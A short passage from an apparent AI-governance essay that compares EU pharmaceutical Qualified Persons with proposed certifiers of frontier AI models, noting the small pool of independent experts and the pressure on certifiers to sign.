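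Finding certifiers is also a problem. Europe has university courses, required experience and several thousand people who have worked as QPs. AI has no equivalent courses or experience requirements, and most people who understand frontier models well enough work for a developer, used to work for one, or have friends who do. Eighteen certifiers would be enough if each of the accord's six companies had three, to allow for illness and disagreement. But a certifier who had made enemies at two or three of those companies might have nowhere left to work, and so would be under more pressure to sign than most QPs ever are.
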